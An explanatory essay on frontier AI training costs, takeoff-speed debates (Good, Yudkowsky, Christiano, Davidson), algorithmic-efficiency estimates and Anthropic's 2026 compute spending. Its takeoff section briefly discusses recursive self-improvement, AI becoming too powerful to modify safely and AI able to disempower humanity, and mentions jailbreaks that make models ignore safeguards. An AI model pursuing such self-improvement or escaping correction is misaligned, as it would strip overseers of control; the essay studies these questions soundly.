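# Training costs and the pace of AI progress: gradual or sudden gains, and who can keep up

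## The question and its basic terms

Developers make large artificial intelligence (AI) models by training, which means running a learning algorithm over vast amounts of text and other data, on many thousands of specialised chips, for weeks or months. A frontier model is one of the most capable at the time of its release, and developing one costs billions of dollars. The cost of matching an existing model's capability falls several-fold a year, as researchers find training methods that need less computation and chip makers sell more computation per dollar.

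This cost structure raises two questions. Does the expense of frontier training keep AI progress gradual, or can it produce sudden gains? And if costs keep falling, which developers could sustain a cycle in which AI systems do the research that leads to better AI systems? Both answers depend heavily on how much of the next improvement must come from more spending rather than better ideas. If each improvement takes ten times as many chips, even a brilliant researcher, human or machine, has to wait for the money and the hardware, but the wait could be short if good ideas are enough.

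Progress is gradual when it stays near its earlier trend, and sudden when many months of progress at the earlier rate arrive at once or within weeks. If the best score on a test has been rising by one point a month, a monthly release that adds one or two points is roughly on trend. A release that adds twelve points is sudden, because at the earlier rate that gain would have taken a year.

### Continuity, speed and concentration

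Much of the older argument about this subject uses the word "takeoff". AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, defines it roughly as AI going from having little influence in the world to having overwhelming influence. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. AI Impacts says the criteria for whether a takeoff has happened are generally ambiguous. This is partly because "slow" and "fast" have come to describe three different things: continuity (whether there are jumps), speed (how long the whole process takes) and concentration (whether one developer gets far ahead of the rest).

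Progress can be continuous and still very fast. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, measured takeoff as the time between AI that could readily perform 20 per cent of the economy's cognitive tasks, weighted by their value, and AI that could perform all of them. Even on a path with no discontinuities, he put the probability of a takeoff of less than a year at about 15 per cent, and of less than five years at about 60 per cent. His best guess was that the more capable AI needs 10,000 times as much computation, after adjusting for better algorithms, and he expected that adjusted quantity to grow more than fivefold a year during the takeoff, perhaps 100-fold. A 10,000-fold increase takes a little under six years at fivefold annual growth and two years at 100-fold.

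Davidson warned that his probabilities were not robust, and they vary considerably with the choice of starting point. Without assuming continuity, he gave a takeoff of under a year a probability of about 25 per cent. That figure dropped to about 10 per cent when he instead measured from the point where AI could do a fifth of the work in AI research to the point where it could do all of it. He guessed that AI's capabilities would take around three years to rise, but that the share of economic tasks people would let AI do would take around ten years to grow from 20 per cent to more than 95 per cent, provided the systems were aligned (that is, they pursued the goals people intended).

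The speed of AI progress has practical consequences whether or not that progress is smooth. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, gives the example of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Developers now patch them in the next version. In a fast takeoff, they might have to find and fix all of them before deployment, because the system could soon become too powerful to modify safely.

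Concentration can vary independently of both the continuity and the speed of progress. Suppose one developer raises the adjusted computation behind its models tenfold a year, while its rivals start from the same level and manage fivefold. After three years the leader has eight times as much as its rivals, though no developer has made a sudden jump. Now suppose a university publishes a method that cuts training costs tenfold, and every developer adopts it within a month. Capabilities jump, but the ranking of developers barely changes.

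### Compute, efficiency and elasticity

In AI, "compute" means computation as a resource, usually measured in arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Training compute is the number of operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training data. By this rule, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP.

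Inference compute is the compute used to run the model after training, for customers or for the developer's own research. At about two operations per parameter per token, the same model needs $2 \times 10^{11}$ FLOP for each token it processes. With as much compute as its training run used, it could therefore process about 6 trillion tokens, which is why a company that can afford to train a capable model can usually afford to run many copies of it.

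Experimental compute is the compute used for trial runs and research rather than for the final training run of a released model. If a developer spends 10 units on the final run and 40 on earlier exploratory and failed runs, an estimate that covers only the final run leaves out four-fifths of the training cost. These figures are invented, but Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that AI companies often use a large part of their compute for experiments.

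A scaling law is an empirical formula that links a model's error to the resources used to train it. The usual form is a power law, in which error falls by a fixed percentage each time compute grows by a fixed factor. With an exponent of 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the error by about 11 per cent. Developers also have to divide the compute between a bigger model and more data. Under "Chinchilla" scaling, a widely used rule for dividing it, a model three times larger is trained on three times the data, which Davidson estimates takes about ten times the compute.

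Better methods shift these curves. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so it doubles when the compute needed halves. Their simplest example is the time it takes to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI. Better algorithms cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. GPT-2 is a small and old target, though, and they add that a fuller account would also examine practical abilities and whether the gains depend on a model's size.

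Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. For example, using four times the training compute with algorithms 2.5 times as efficient gives ten times the effective compute. A compute overhang is a buildup of unused affordable compute or efficiency gains that a developer can draw on to scale up quickly. A company whose largest training run used $10^{25}$ FLOP, but whose chips could support a run of $10^{26}$, could scale up tenfold without buying more chips.

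Capability itself is harder to measure than any of these quantities. One common measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), for which the research institute Epoch AI combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. Another is the time horizon, which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates from the length of the tasks a model can complete. Cunningham and colleagues use the ECI for their calculations but acknowledge that both measures have flaws.

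Elasticities link compute, algorithms and capability. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent and the others stay the same. If research output has an elasticity of 0.5 with respect to experimental compute, 1 per cent more compute brings 0.5 per cent more output. Doubling the compute brings about 41 per cent more output if the elasticity stays constant.

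Self-sustaining acceleration means AI progress that keeps speeding up even when human researchers, chips and other outside inputs do not grow. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, this requires the feedback loops to have a combined elasticity above one. It is a stronger claim than full automation of AI research, because machines could do all of the research and progress could still slow down if each discovery made the next one harder to find. It is weaker than an "intelligence explosion", by which they mean capabilities going to infinity in finite time. A developer can also compound its gains by selling AI services and buying more chips with the revenue, but that acceleration relies on a growing outside input and lasts only as long as someone can keep supplying chips.

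### Two costs that move in opposite directions

The cost of the newest frontier model and the cost of a fixed capability are easy to confuse, and a little algebra keeps them apart. Let $S$ be the spending on a final training run, $p$ the number of operations a dollar buys, and $A$ algorithmic efficiency. The effective compute of the run is

$$E = A \times p \times S$$

and the cost of reaching some fixed level $E^*$ is

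$$\text{cost of } E^* = \frac{E^*}{A \times p}.$$

When algorithms and chips improve, $A$ and $p$ rise and the cost of $E^*$ falls. $S$ need not fall, because a developer that wants to stay at the frontier can put the savings into a larger run and add more money.

If frontier spending and $A \times p$ each triple every year (invented round numbers), a model that costs 1 billion dollars to train today will cost about 111 million to match in two years. By then, a frontier training run will cost 9 billion dollars and have 81 times the effective compute of today's. A smaller company with 111 million dollars could therefore reach today's frontier two years late, but it would be far behind the frontier of that date. This calculation also assumes that everyone has the same $A$. If the leaders keep their best methods secret, the follower's costs fall more slowly than theirs.

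### Where the argument began

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, I. J. Good (1962), a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, considered how the cost of a machine would rise with its intelligence. He thought a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times as much as one with that of a small lizard, but that "a further small percentage increase in cost" would then buy a baby Newton. People could teach this machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected explosive scientific progress to follow, and guessed 1978 as the date. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought the odds were against it.

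Good's better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, followed in 1965. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues answer that an explosion may well not follow if ideas become harder to find or if the process of machines improving machines runs short of some other input.

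In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated, in a long series of blog posts, whether generally intelligent AIs could improve their own capabilities very quickly, a process they nicknamed "foom". Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, later recast the dispute as a question about what return an AI gets from investing its intelligence in making itself more intelligent. He labelled this return $k$, after the multiplication factor in a nuclear reactor, and set out three cases.

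If $k$ is below one, the result is a fizzle. For example, suppose cognitive work $w$ yields an improvement of only $\log(w)$. The first 1,000 units of work then yield 6.908 units, and reinvesting those raises the yield only to 6.915, after which it hardly changes. If $k$ is slightly above one, the result is a combustion, and if it is far above one, an explosion. In a combustion, AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy, and no single system contributes more than a small part of the progress. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed it.

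His evidence was mixed. Running the same chess program on exponentially more computing power had produced only linear gains in its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, which suggests diminishing returns. But chess algorithms had lately been improving much faster than chess hardware. And human evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, a comparison he called "incredibly oversimplified". Whether a linear Elo gain counts as a poor return also depends on what the chess program is for, since equal steps in Elo mean equal odds of beating the previous version.

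The reactor also shows why the length of a loop matters as much as its return. In Enrico Fermi's first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, $k$ was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes, because growth depended on a small share of neutrons that were released late. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had produced the same $k$ alone, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky said he was not arguing by analogy, but he called an AI "prompt critical" if it could reinvest its gains quickly, without first waiting for new chip factories. A loop that depends on revenue and factories can have a good return and still take years to complete.

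In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that the rate at which intelligence improves equals optimization power (the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (how strongly the system resists improvement). If effort doubles while recalcitrance triples, progress slows to two-thirds of its earlier rate. The ratio is only as informative as our knowledge of recalcitrance, and the evidence on recalcitrance is mixed. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* notes that costs in many industries fall exponentially as production grows, but that production takes less time to double than costs take to halve. In many other cases, returns diminish as effort accumulates.

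Hanson had expected the first human-level AIs to be uploaded human brains, but machine learning advanced much faster than brain uploading. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how the AI researcher Paul Christiano took over the gradualist side of the debate. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) contrasted a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous acceleration spread more widely, which linked how gradual progress is to how concentrated it is. He thought continuous acceleration was more likely, mainly because someone will probably build a slightly worse version of a powerful AI before anyone builds the powerful one.

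Under Christiano's definition, which has outlasted most of its rivals, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. An eight-year doubling must also come before a two-year one. The four-year interval must end before the one-year interval begins, because otherwise almost any acceleration would count as slow. Output doubles in about 23 years at 3 per cent annual growth and in four years at about 19 per cent, so even a "slow" takeoff would be faster than any growth the world economy has had.

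A statistician could check this definition, but economic output is an imperfect measure of capability. Davidson put a probability of about 15 per cent on AI adding less than 3 trillion dollars a year to the economy before it becomes able to disempower humanity, partly because businesses take time to adopt new tools. In that case, capabilities could rise smoothly for years without the four-year doubling in output ever occurring. Output figures also don't measure concentration, since a four-year doubling could come from one company's models or from fifty companies'.

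## What it costs to develop a frontier model

The spending term $S$ in the formula for effective compute covers only the final training run. The developer also pays for experiments, staff and data before it has a model to sell, and for serving customers afterward.

Experiments here include trial runs, as well as the testing and fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) that turn a raw model into a product. Staff costs are salaries and shares for researchers, engineers and managers. Data costs include licences for text and wages for the people who write or grade training examples. Serving costs are for the inference compute used to answer customers' requests.

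### Fixed and variable costs

For any one model, the final run, the experiments, the staff and the data are fixed costs. The developer pays for most of them before the first sale, and pays the same amount whether a thousand people or a hundred million go on to use the model. Serving is a variable cost, which grows with use. If $F$ is the total fixed cost, $q$ the quantity sold and $c$ the cost of serving one unit, then

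$$\text{average cost} = \frac{F}{q} + c.$$

Suppose a model costs 1 billion dollars to develop and 1 dollar per million tokens to serve (both figures are invented).

| Tokens sold | Development cost per million tokens | Serving cost per million tokens | Average cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion | $10.00 | $1.00 | $11.00 |
| 1,000 trillion | $1.00 | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| 10,000 trillion | $0.10 | $1.00 | $1.10 |

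At a price of 3 dollars per million tokens, each million sold contributes 2 dollars towards the development cost, so the developer breaks even after selling 500 trillion tokens. If its next model costs 3.5 times as much to develop and nothing else changes, it has to sell 1,750 trillion before customers switch to a better model. Average cost keeps falling as sales rise, which favours the developer with the most customers. The argument that frontier AI is a natural monopoly starts from this advantage.

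### Three ways to estimate the bill

Developers rarely publish what a training run cost, so outsiders estimate it from the number of chips and the length of the run. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates costs in three ways. Its main sample is 41 models published between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the top ten by training compute when it was released.

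Their preferred method adds up hardware and energy. A developer still has its chips when a run ends, so the method counts only the value the chips lose during the run. This is called amortizing the hardware. Chips lose value mainly because newer ones offer more performance per dollar, and Cottier and colleagues took the rate of that improvement, 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, as the rate of depreciation. If a chip costs $P$, including its share of the server and the network, and training starts $t$ years after the developer gets it, its value at the start is

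$$V = \frac{P}{10^{0.14t}}.$$

After one year the chip is worth about 72 per cent of its price. The hardware cost of the run is then approximately

$$V \times \frac{\text{chip-hours}}{8{,}760} \times 0.32,$$

where chip-hours are the number of chips times the hours they run, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 (0.14 times the natural logarithm of 10) is the yearly rate at which the chip is losing value when the run starts.

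A hypothetical training run that used 10,000 new chips for 90 days, at $30,000 a chip, would take 21.6 million chip-hours and have a hardware cost of about $24 million. With year-old chips, the hardware cost would be about $17 million.

Energy is an additional cost, calculated by multiplying the chip-hours by the chip's rated power, the average share of that power it draws, an allowance for cooling and other overheads, and the price of electricity. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, with 0.7-kilowatt chips that draw three-quarters of their rated power and a 20 per cent overhead, the invented run uses about 1.4 million dollars of electricity. Across the real models, Cottier and colleagues found that energy averaged 9 per cent of the combined cost of hardware and energy. The AI chips made up 44 per cent, the rest of the servers 29 per cent and the network between servers 17 per cent.

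The result is far lower than the price of the hardware. In the invented example, the chips cost 300 million dollars, more than ten times the cost of the run. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, the estimates are 40 million dollars for the run and 800 million for the hardware. The lower figure suits a company that will use the chips for something else afterwards. A newcomer would have to raise an amount closer to the higher figure before it could start.

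The cost of Google's models is harder to estimate because Google trains them on its own chips, called TPUs, which it does not sell. Cottier and colleagues made a low estimate of the cost per chip from manufacturing costs and a high one from the prices of comparable chips, then took the geometric mean. For one TPU generation, the two estimates were about $2,200 and $12,100, which gave a mean of about $5,200. Partly because of this method, their estimate for Google's Gemini Ultra was $30 million, less than for GPT-4, although Epoch AI puts its training compute at more than twice GPT-4's.

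The second method multiplies the chip-hours by the price of renting a chip from a cloud provider. At 2 dollars an hour, the invented run would cost about 43 million dollars, compared with 25 million for hardware and energy. For real models, the cloud method gave estimates about twice as high on average. Cottier and colleagues think it usually overestimates the cost, since most frontier developers own their chips or negotiate private rates.

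The third method covers the whole development of a model, including staff. It takes more work, and the researchers applied it to only four models: GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3. To include experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning, they multiplied the compute of the final run by a factor they thought was between 1.2 and 4. They estimated staff costs by multiplying four numbers: the contributors named on the research paper, the share of a full-time job each had probably given to the project, annual pay, and the length of the project. Their median guesses were 20 per cent of a full-time job for most contributors and annual pay of 330,000 dollars, including shares, taxes and benefits. At those medians, GPT-4's 284 contributors amount to 57 full-time staff, costing about 19 million dollars a year.

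Staff made up 29 to 49 per cent of the full development cost, hardware 47 to 64 per cent and energy 2 to 6 per cent. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the hardware cost of development rose from 4 million to 90 million dollars, but the staff share hardly changed because the number of contributors also rose, from 25 to 284. Cottier and colleagues warn against projecting the staff share forward from so few models, and think the highest share, for Gemini Ultra, is unusual because its paper lists 941 contributors and Google gets its chips cheaply. None of the three methods includes the cost of acquiring data, or of the data centre beyond the training cluster.

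### How fast the cost has grown

The cost of a frontier training run, estimated by the hardware and energy method, grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 (90 per cent confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9), doubling about every nine months. Estimates based on cloud prices gave almost the same rate, 2.5-fold a year. Excluding models trained on TPUs raised the rate to about threefold a year, a bigger difference than the choice of method made.

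The 2.4-fold rate comes from data that end in 2023. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard last updated on 5 November, puts growth in training costs at 3.5-fold a year. The two rates most likely differ because they cover different models and years. The 2.4-fold rate covers the largest models of any kind since 2016, and Epoch AI's cost table for it includes image classifiers and game-playing systems from the early years. The newer rate appears alongside a trend for frontier language models only, whose training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI's figure for growth in chip performance per dollar, 49 per cent a year, covers only the period since 2023. If chips had improved at that rate since 2020, fivefold growth in compute would have raised costs about 3.4-fold a year, close to the published rate. Epoch AI does not reconcile the two rates, so this explanation is an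 inference.

If the cost of a training run grows 2.4-fold a year from GPT-4's 40 million dollars in March 2023, it will reach about 1.1 billion dollars at the start of 2027. At 3.5-fold a year, it will reach about 4.7 billion. Grok 4, the most recent model in Epoch AI's table, falls between the two trends. xAI released it in July 2025 after a training run of about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP that cost an estimated 500 million dollars. That is 12.5 times the cost of GPT-4 in a little over two years, or about threefold growth a year, though two models from different companies aren't enough to show which trend is right.

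### The final run and everything around it

Cottier and colleagues assumed that total development compute is 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, which means the final run accounts for 25 to 83 per cent of the total. For GPT-4, the 40 million dollars for the final run is a little under half of the 90 million for hardware over the whole of development. This share mostly follows from their assumption and is not an independent measurement of how OpenAI divided its compute. The midpoint of the assumed range, on the logarithmic scale they used, is about 2.2, and 2.2 times 40 million is 88 million. They based the range on evidence about GPT-3 and the open models OPT-175B and BLOOM, and about Meta's computing infrastructure in general.

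In October 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that the final run took a much smaller share, about 10 per cent of all the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024. That implies a multiplier of ten, well above the range of 1.2 to 4.

Some of the gap arises because the estimates cover different things. Cottier and colleagues tried to count the compute behind one model, whereas a company's annual research budget also covers projects that never lead to a product and models due a year or two later. An experiment in 2024 may improve three later models, and there is no single correct way to divide its cost among them. The company-wide figure is more useful for judging who can stay at the frontier, because a developer that paid only for final runs would soon have no new methods to use in them. If a final run costs $500 million and takes a tenth of the research compute, the developer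 spends $5 billion on research compute in total.

### Anthropic's compute bill

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has since disclosed spending on this scale in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October. Companies must file this document with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses were 8.945 billion dollars in the first half of 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026), which took the figure from the filing. They were 2.33 billion dollars in the first half of 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

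Anthropic did not disclose how it divided this compute between customers and research. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimated the split from the compute bill and the cost of revenue, which is mainly the cost of running Claude for paying customers.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
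| Compute and infrastructure, all uses | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | Anthropic's filing |
| Cost of revenue | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | Anthropic's filing |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | Estimate by Tom's Hardware |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | Estimate by Tom's Hardware |
| Paying customers' share of compute, at most | 44% | 27% | Estimate by Tom's Hardware |

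Paying customers accounted for at most 27 per cent of the compute bill. That figure assumes the whole cost of revenue went on compute, and their share would be smaller if any of it went on something else. Subtracting free use as well leaves at least 5.93 billion dollars, or 66 per cent of the bill, for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

On these estimates, spending on training, research and internal use, which does not depend on sales, grew about fivefold in a year, while the cost of serving paying customers grew 2.3-fold. A chip shortage may have exaggerated the difference. Anthropic reported that its customers wanted more compute than it had, and Tom's Hardware notes that this may have held serving costs down.

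The shortage also complicates the distinction between fixed and variable costs. Anthropic orders most of its compute well in advance and records the expense as the capacity becomes available, whether or not customers use it. Most of the compute bill is therefore fixed over a few months, including the part that serves customers. Anthropic manages its chips as one pool for all workloads, so when all the chips are busy, serving another customer displaces research they could have done.

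The alternative is to rent more chips at short notice, which Anthropic did on a large scale in the third quarter. Its compute and infrastructure expenses that quarter were 9.863 billion dollars, according to the research firm Sacra, more than in the whole first half of the year. They also exceeded the 7.3 billion dollars that Anthropic spent on compute in all of 2025, a figure from a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in the newsletter thezvi. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) examines an amended filing of 2 November, in which Anthropic put its spending on compute under short-term commitments at 5.0 billion dollars and said that this "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts.

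About half of the quarter's compute bill was for short-term compute at premium prices, so spending probably grew faster than the amount of computation it bought. If the premium was 50 per cent (an invented figure), the same short-term compute would have cost 3.3 billion dollars under long contracts, and the quarter's bill would have been about 8.2 billion. Anthropic expects to use more short-term compute in the near term, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026).

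Compute has become Anthropic's largest operating expense. It accounted for 18.8 billion of the 34.5 billion dollars in operating expenses over the first nine months of 2026, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that operating expenses rose from 10.6 billion dollars in the second quarter to 17.5 billion in the third. The third-quarter total includes 2 billion dollars of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations, so compute does not explain all of the increase.

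Staff costs are harder to compare with the earlier estimates. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September. At the median pay that Cottier and colleagues assumed, they would cost about 1.7 billion dollars a year, less than a fifth of the compute bill for the third quarter alone. That pay is based on data from around 2023 and is probably too low for Anthropic now, especially where shares make up much of the pay. The headcount also includes people who do no research. Even so, staff would make up 29 to 49 per cent of the total, as they did for the older models, only if Anthropic paid them far more than those models' developers paid theirs.

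OpenAI's public figures come from the press rather than from a regulatory filing. The journalist Ed Zitron obtained its audited statement for 2025, and the *Financial Times* verified his reporting. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that the statement shows total costs of $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute.

### What the accounts leave out

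Neither company's published totals show the cost of a single training run. The latest entry in Epoch AI's table of training costs is Grok 4, so the table has no estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026. It also includes no OpenAI model after GPT-4 and no Anthropic models.

On rough estimates, one Anthropic training run in the first half of 2026 could have taken between 8 and 59 per cent of the 5.93 billion dollars for training, research and internal use. The low figure assumes that the run cost 500 million dollars, the same as Grok 4. But Anthropic rents much of its compute, and rental prices give estimates about twice as high, which raises the share to 17 per cent. The share reaches 59 per cent if the run was also 3.5 times as expensive as Grok 4's, as a year's growth at the current rate estimated by Epoch AI would suggest. Anthropic doesn't give its computing capacity in gigawatts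 or a breakdown by type of chip, so outsiders can't narrow this range by estimating chip-hours from its accounts.

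## How quickly the cost of a given capability falls

The cost of a fixed capability, $E^*/(A \times p)$, falls as algorithmic efficiency $A$ and the number of operations per dollar $p$ grow. If $p$ grows by a factor $g_p$ a year and $A$ by a factor $g_A$, then

$$\text{yearly fall in cost} = g_p \times g_A.$$

Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year, and a common estimate is that algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year. Together these rates cut the cost of a given capability about 4.5-fold a year, so one that costs 1 billion dollars to reach today would cost about 224 million after one year, 50 million after two and 11 million after three.

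Better chips alone would cut the cost to $302 million in three years, while better algorithms alone would cut it to $37 million. Most of the fall therefore depends on the estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year, which is much less certain than the figure for chips. Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year, partly because researchers use the term for different quantities. The calculation also leaves out other development costs, such as salaries, which don't fall 4.5-fold a year.

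### Chip performance per dollar

Epoch AI estimates that the performance bought by the average dollar spent on AI chips, measured quarterly in constant 2025 dollars, has grown an average of 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Blackwell, a newer generation of Nvidia chips, grew to a majority of new spending. Growth in any single year could therefore differ substantially from 1.49-fold even if the average holds.

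Chip performance per dollar seems to have risen at a similar rate over a longer period. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* compares Nvidia's P100, launched in 2016, with its GB300. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much but delivers roughly 200 times the performance, so it is about 37 times as cost-effective. That is also a gain of about 49 per cent a year over the nine years to 2025.

The average chip purchase delivers less performance per dollar than the best chip on the market, because most of the money goes to Nvidia, which has relatively high profit margins. Google's TPU v6e offers more performance per dollar than the average. If Nvidia cut its margins, $p$ would rise even if the chips didn't improve.

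### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Researchers infer algorithmic efficiency from each model's training compute, capability and release date. One method is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and fit a line to their compute over time. If the first model needed $10^{25}$ FLOP and another needed $10^{24}$ a year later, efficiency grew tenfold in that year.

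With few models, this method can give absurd results. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI released about a month after Grok 4 and which performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. If the compute needed fell fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of $5^{12}$, or about 244 million, in a year.

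The other method fits a statistical model to all the data at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from a scaling law in which a model's error $L$ depends on its number of parameters $N$ and its tokens of training data $D$. They then let both become more effective each year:

$$L = L_0 + \frac{a}{N_{\text{eff}}^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\beta}}, \qquad N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{g_N t}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{g_D t}.$$

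Here $L_0$ is the error that no model can remove, $t$ is the number of years since a reference date, and the other letters are estimated constants. Training compute is proportional to $N \times D$, so the compute needed for a given error falls by a factor of $e^{g_N + g_D}$ a year. For example, if reaching a given error requires a 40 per cent smaller model and 40 per cent less data each year, the compute needed falls to 36 per cent of the previous year's level, a 2.8-fold reduction.

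"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. That means it fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year, which later writers round to three. The estimate covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It also assumes that all developers are equally good at any one time. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the result badly, and Anson Ho, the paper's lead author, accepts that the true rate of progress might be as much as nine times slower.

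How much progress is credited to better algorithms also depends on the performance target. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that an easier target would have made algorithms look less important, since early designs could reach it with a little more compute. With a hard enough target, early designs might need impossible amounts of compute, and better algorithms would seem to account for almost all the progress.

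Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the ECI to measure capability. In their main method, a model's capability is

$$C = k \log F + b,$$

where $F$ is training compute and $b$ is the quality of the developer's methods. To express a rise in $b$ as a saving in compute, they need to know $k$, the effect of compute on capability. Suppose better methods add 8 points a year. If tenfold more compute adds 10 points, those methods are worth $10^{0.8}$, or about 6.3 times the compute. If it adds only 6 points, they are worth about 21.5 times the compute.

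These numbers are invented, but the real estimates vary just as much. The main method gave an estimate of sixfold a year, and an alternative statistical method gave 20-fold. The estimate of $k$ came from only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama families.

Ho's best guess, after weighing the published estimates, is about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold. This covers all of training, including post-training, the fine-tuning and trial-and-error learning that follow pretraining. Developers disclose little about how much compute post-training takes, so he estimated that part without a measured trend. He acknowledges that his guess could easily change.

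### Catching up and moving the frontier

The highest estimates come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) is about catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some model has already reached. Frontier progress is the improvement, due to better algorithms, in the best capability anyone can reach with a given amount of compute. It is harder to measure because we would need to know how well an old method would have done with far more compute than anyone gave it.

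Catch-up can be faster than frontier progress because followers can learn from the leader's model. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Ho cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of BERT, an older language model, with 3 per cent of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself. Followers also know that the capability is possible, which a pioneer can't be sure of.

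MIRI's analysis covers models from 2023 to 2025 and uses an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of a series of scores, it fits a line through the models that reached that score with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed to reach a given score fell by a median of 16-fold a year, with rates for individual scores ranging from about twofold to 30,000-fold. A mean using weights the analyst chose by judgement was 57-fold, rounded to 60 in the title. With other evidence included, the overall estimate was 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to 200-fold.

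For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, came out about seven and a half months after the company's Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about 40-fold a year.

In the discussion under *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a critic suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had produced the high rates. The analyst removed both, which lowered the weighted mean to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the claim. Other objections are stronger. Developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks, and newer models often "reason" at length before answering, which saves training compute but uses more inference compute. The smaller Qwen model costs more to use than the one it beat because it writes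 many more tokens. Even so, the critic expected about a 13-fold fall over the following year on the same index, and agreed that threefold is too low for catch-up.

Catch-up is the right quantity for estimating the cost of matching an existing model, provided the follower can learn from the leader. The table applies each estimate to a capability that costs $1 billion today, assuming chips improve 1.49-fold a year.

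| Estimate | Algorithmic gain per year | What it covers | Cost after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | About 3-fold | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | $224 million |
| Cunningham and colleagues, citing Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold | All stages of training | $192 million |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | 6-fold | Mostly pretraining | $112 million |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | 10-fold | All stages of training | $67 million |
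| MIRI, median | 16-fold | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | $42 million |
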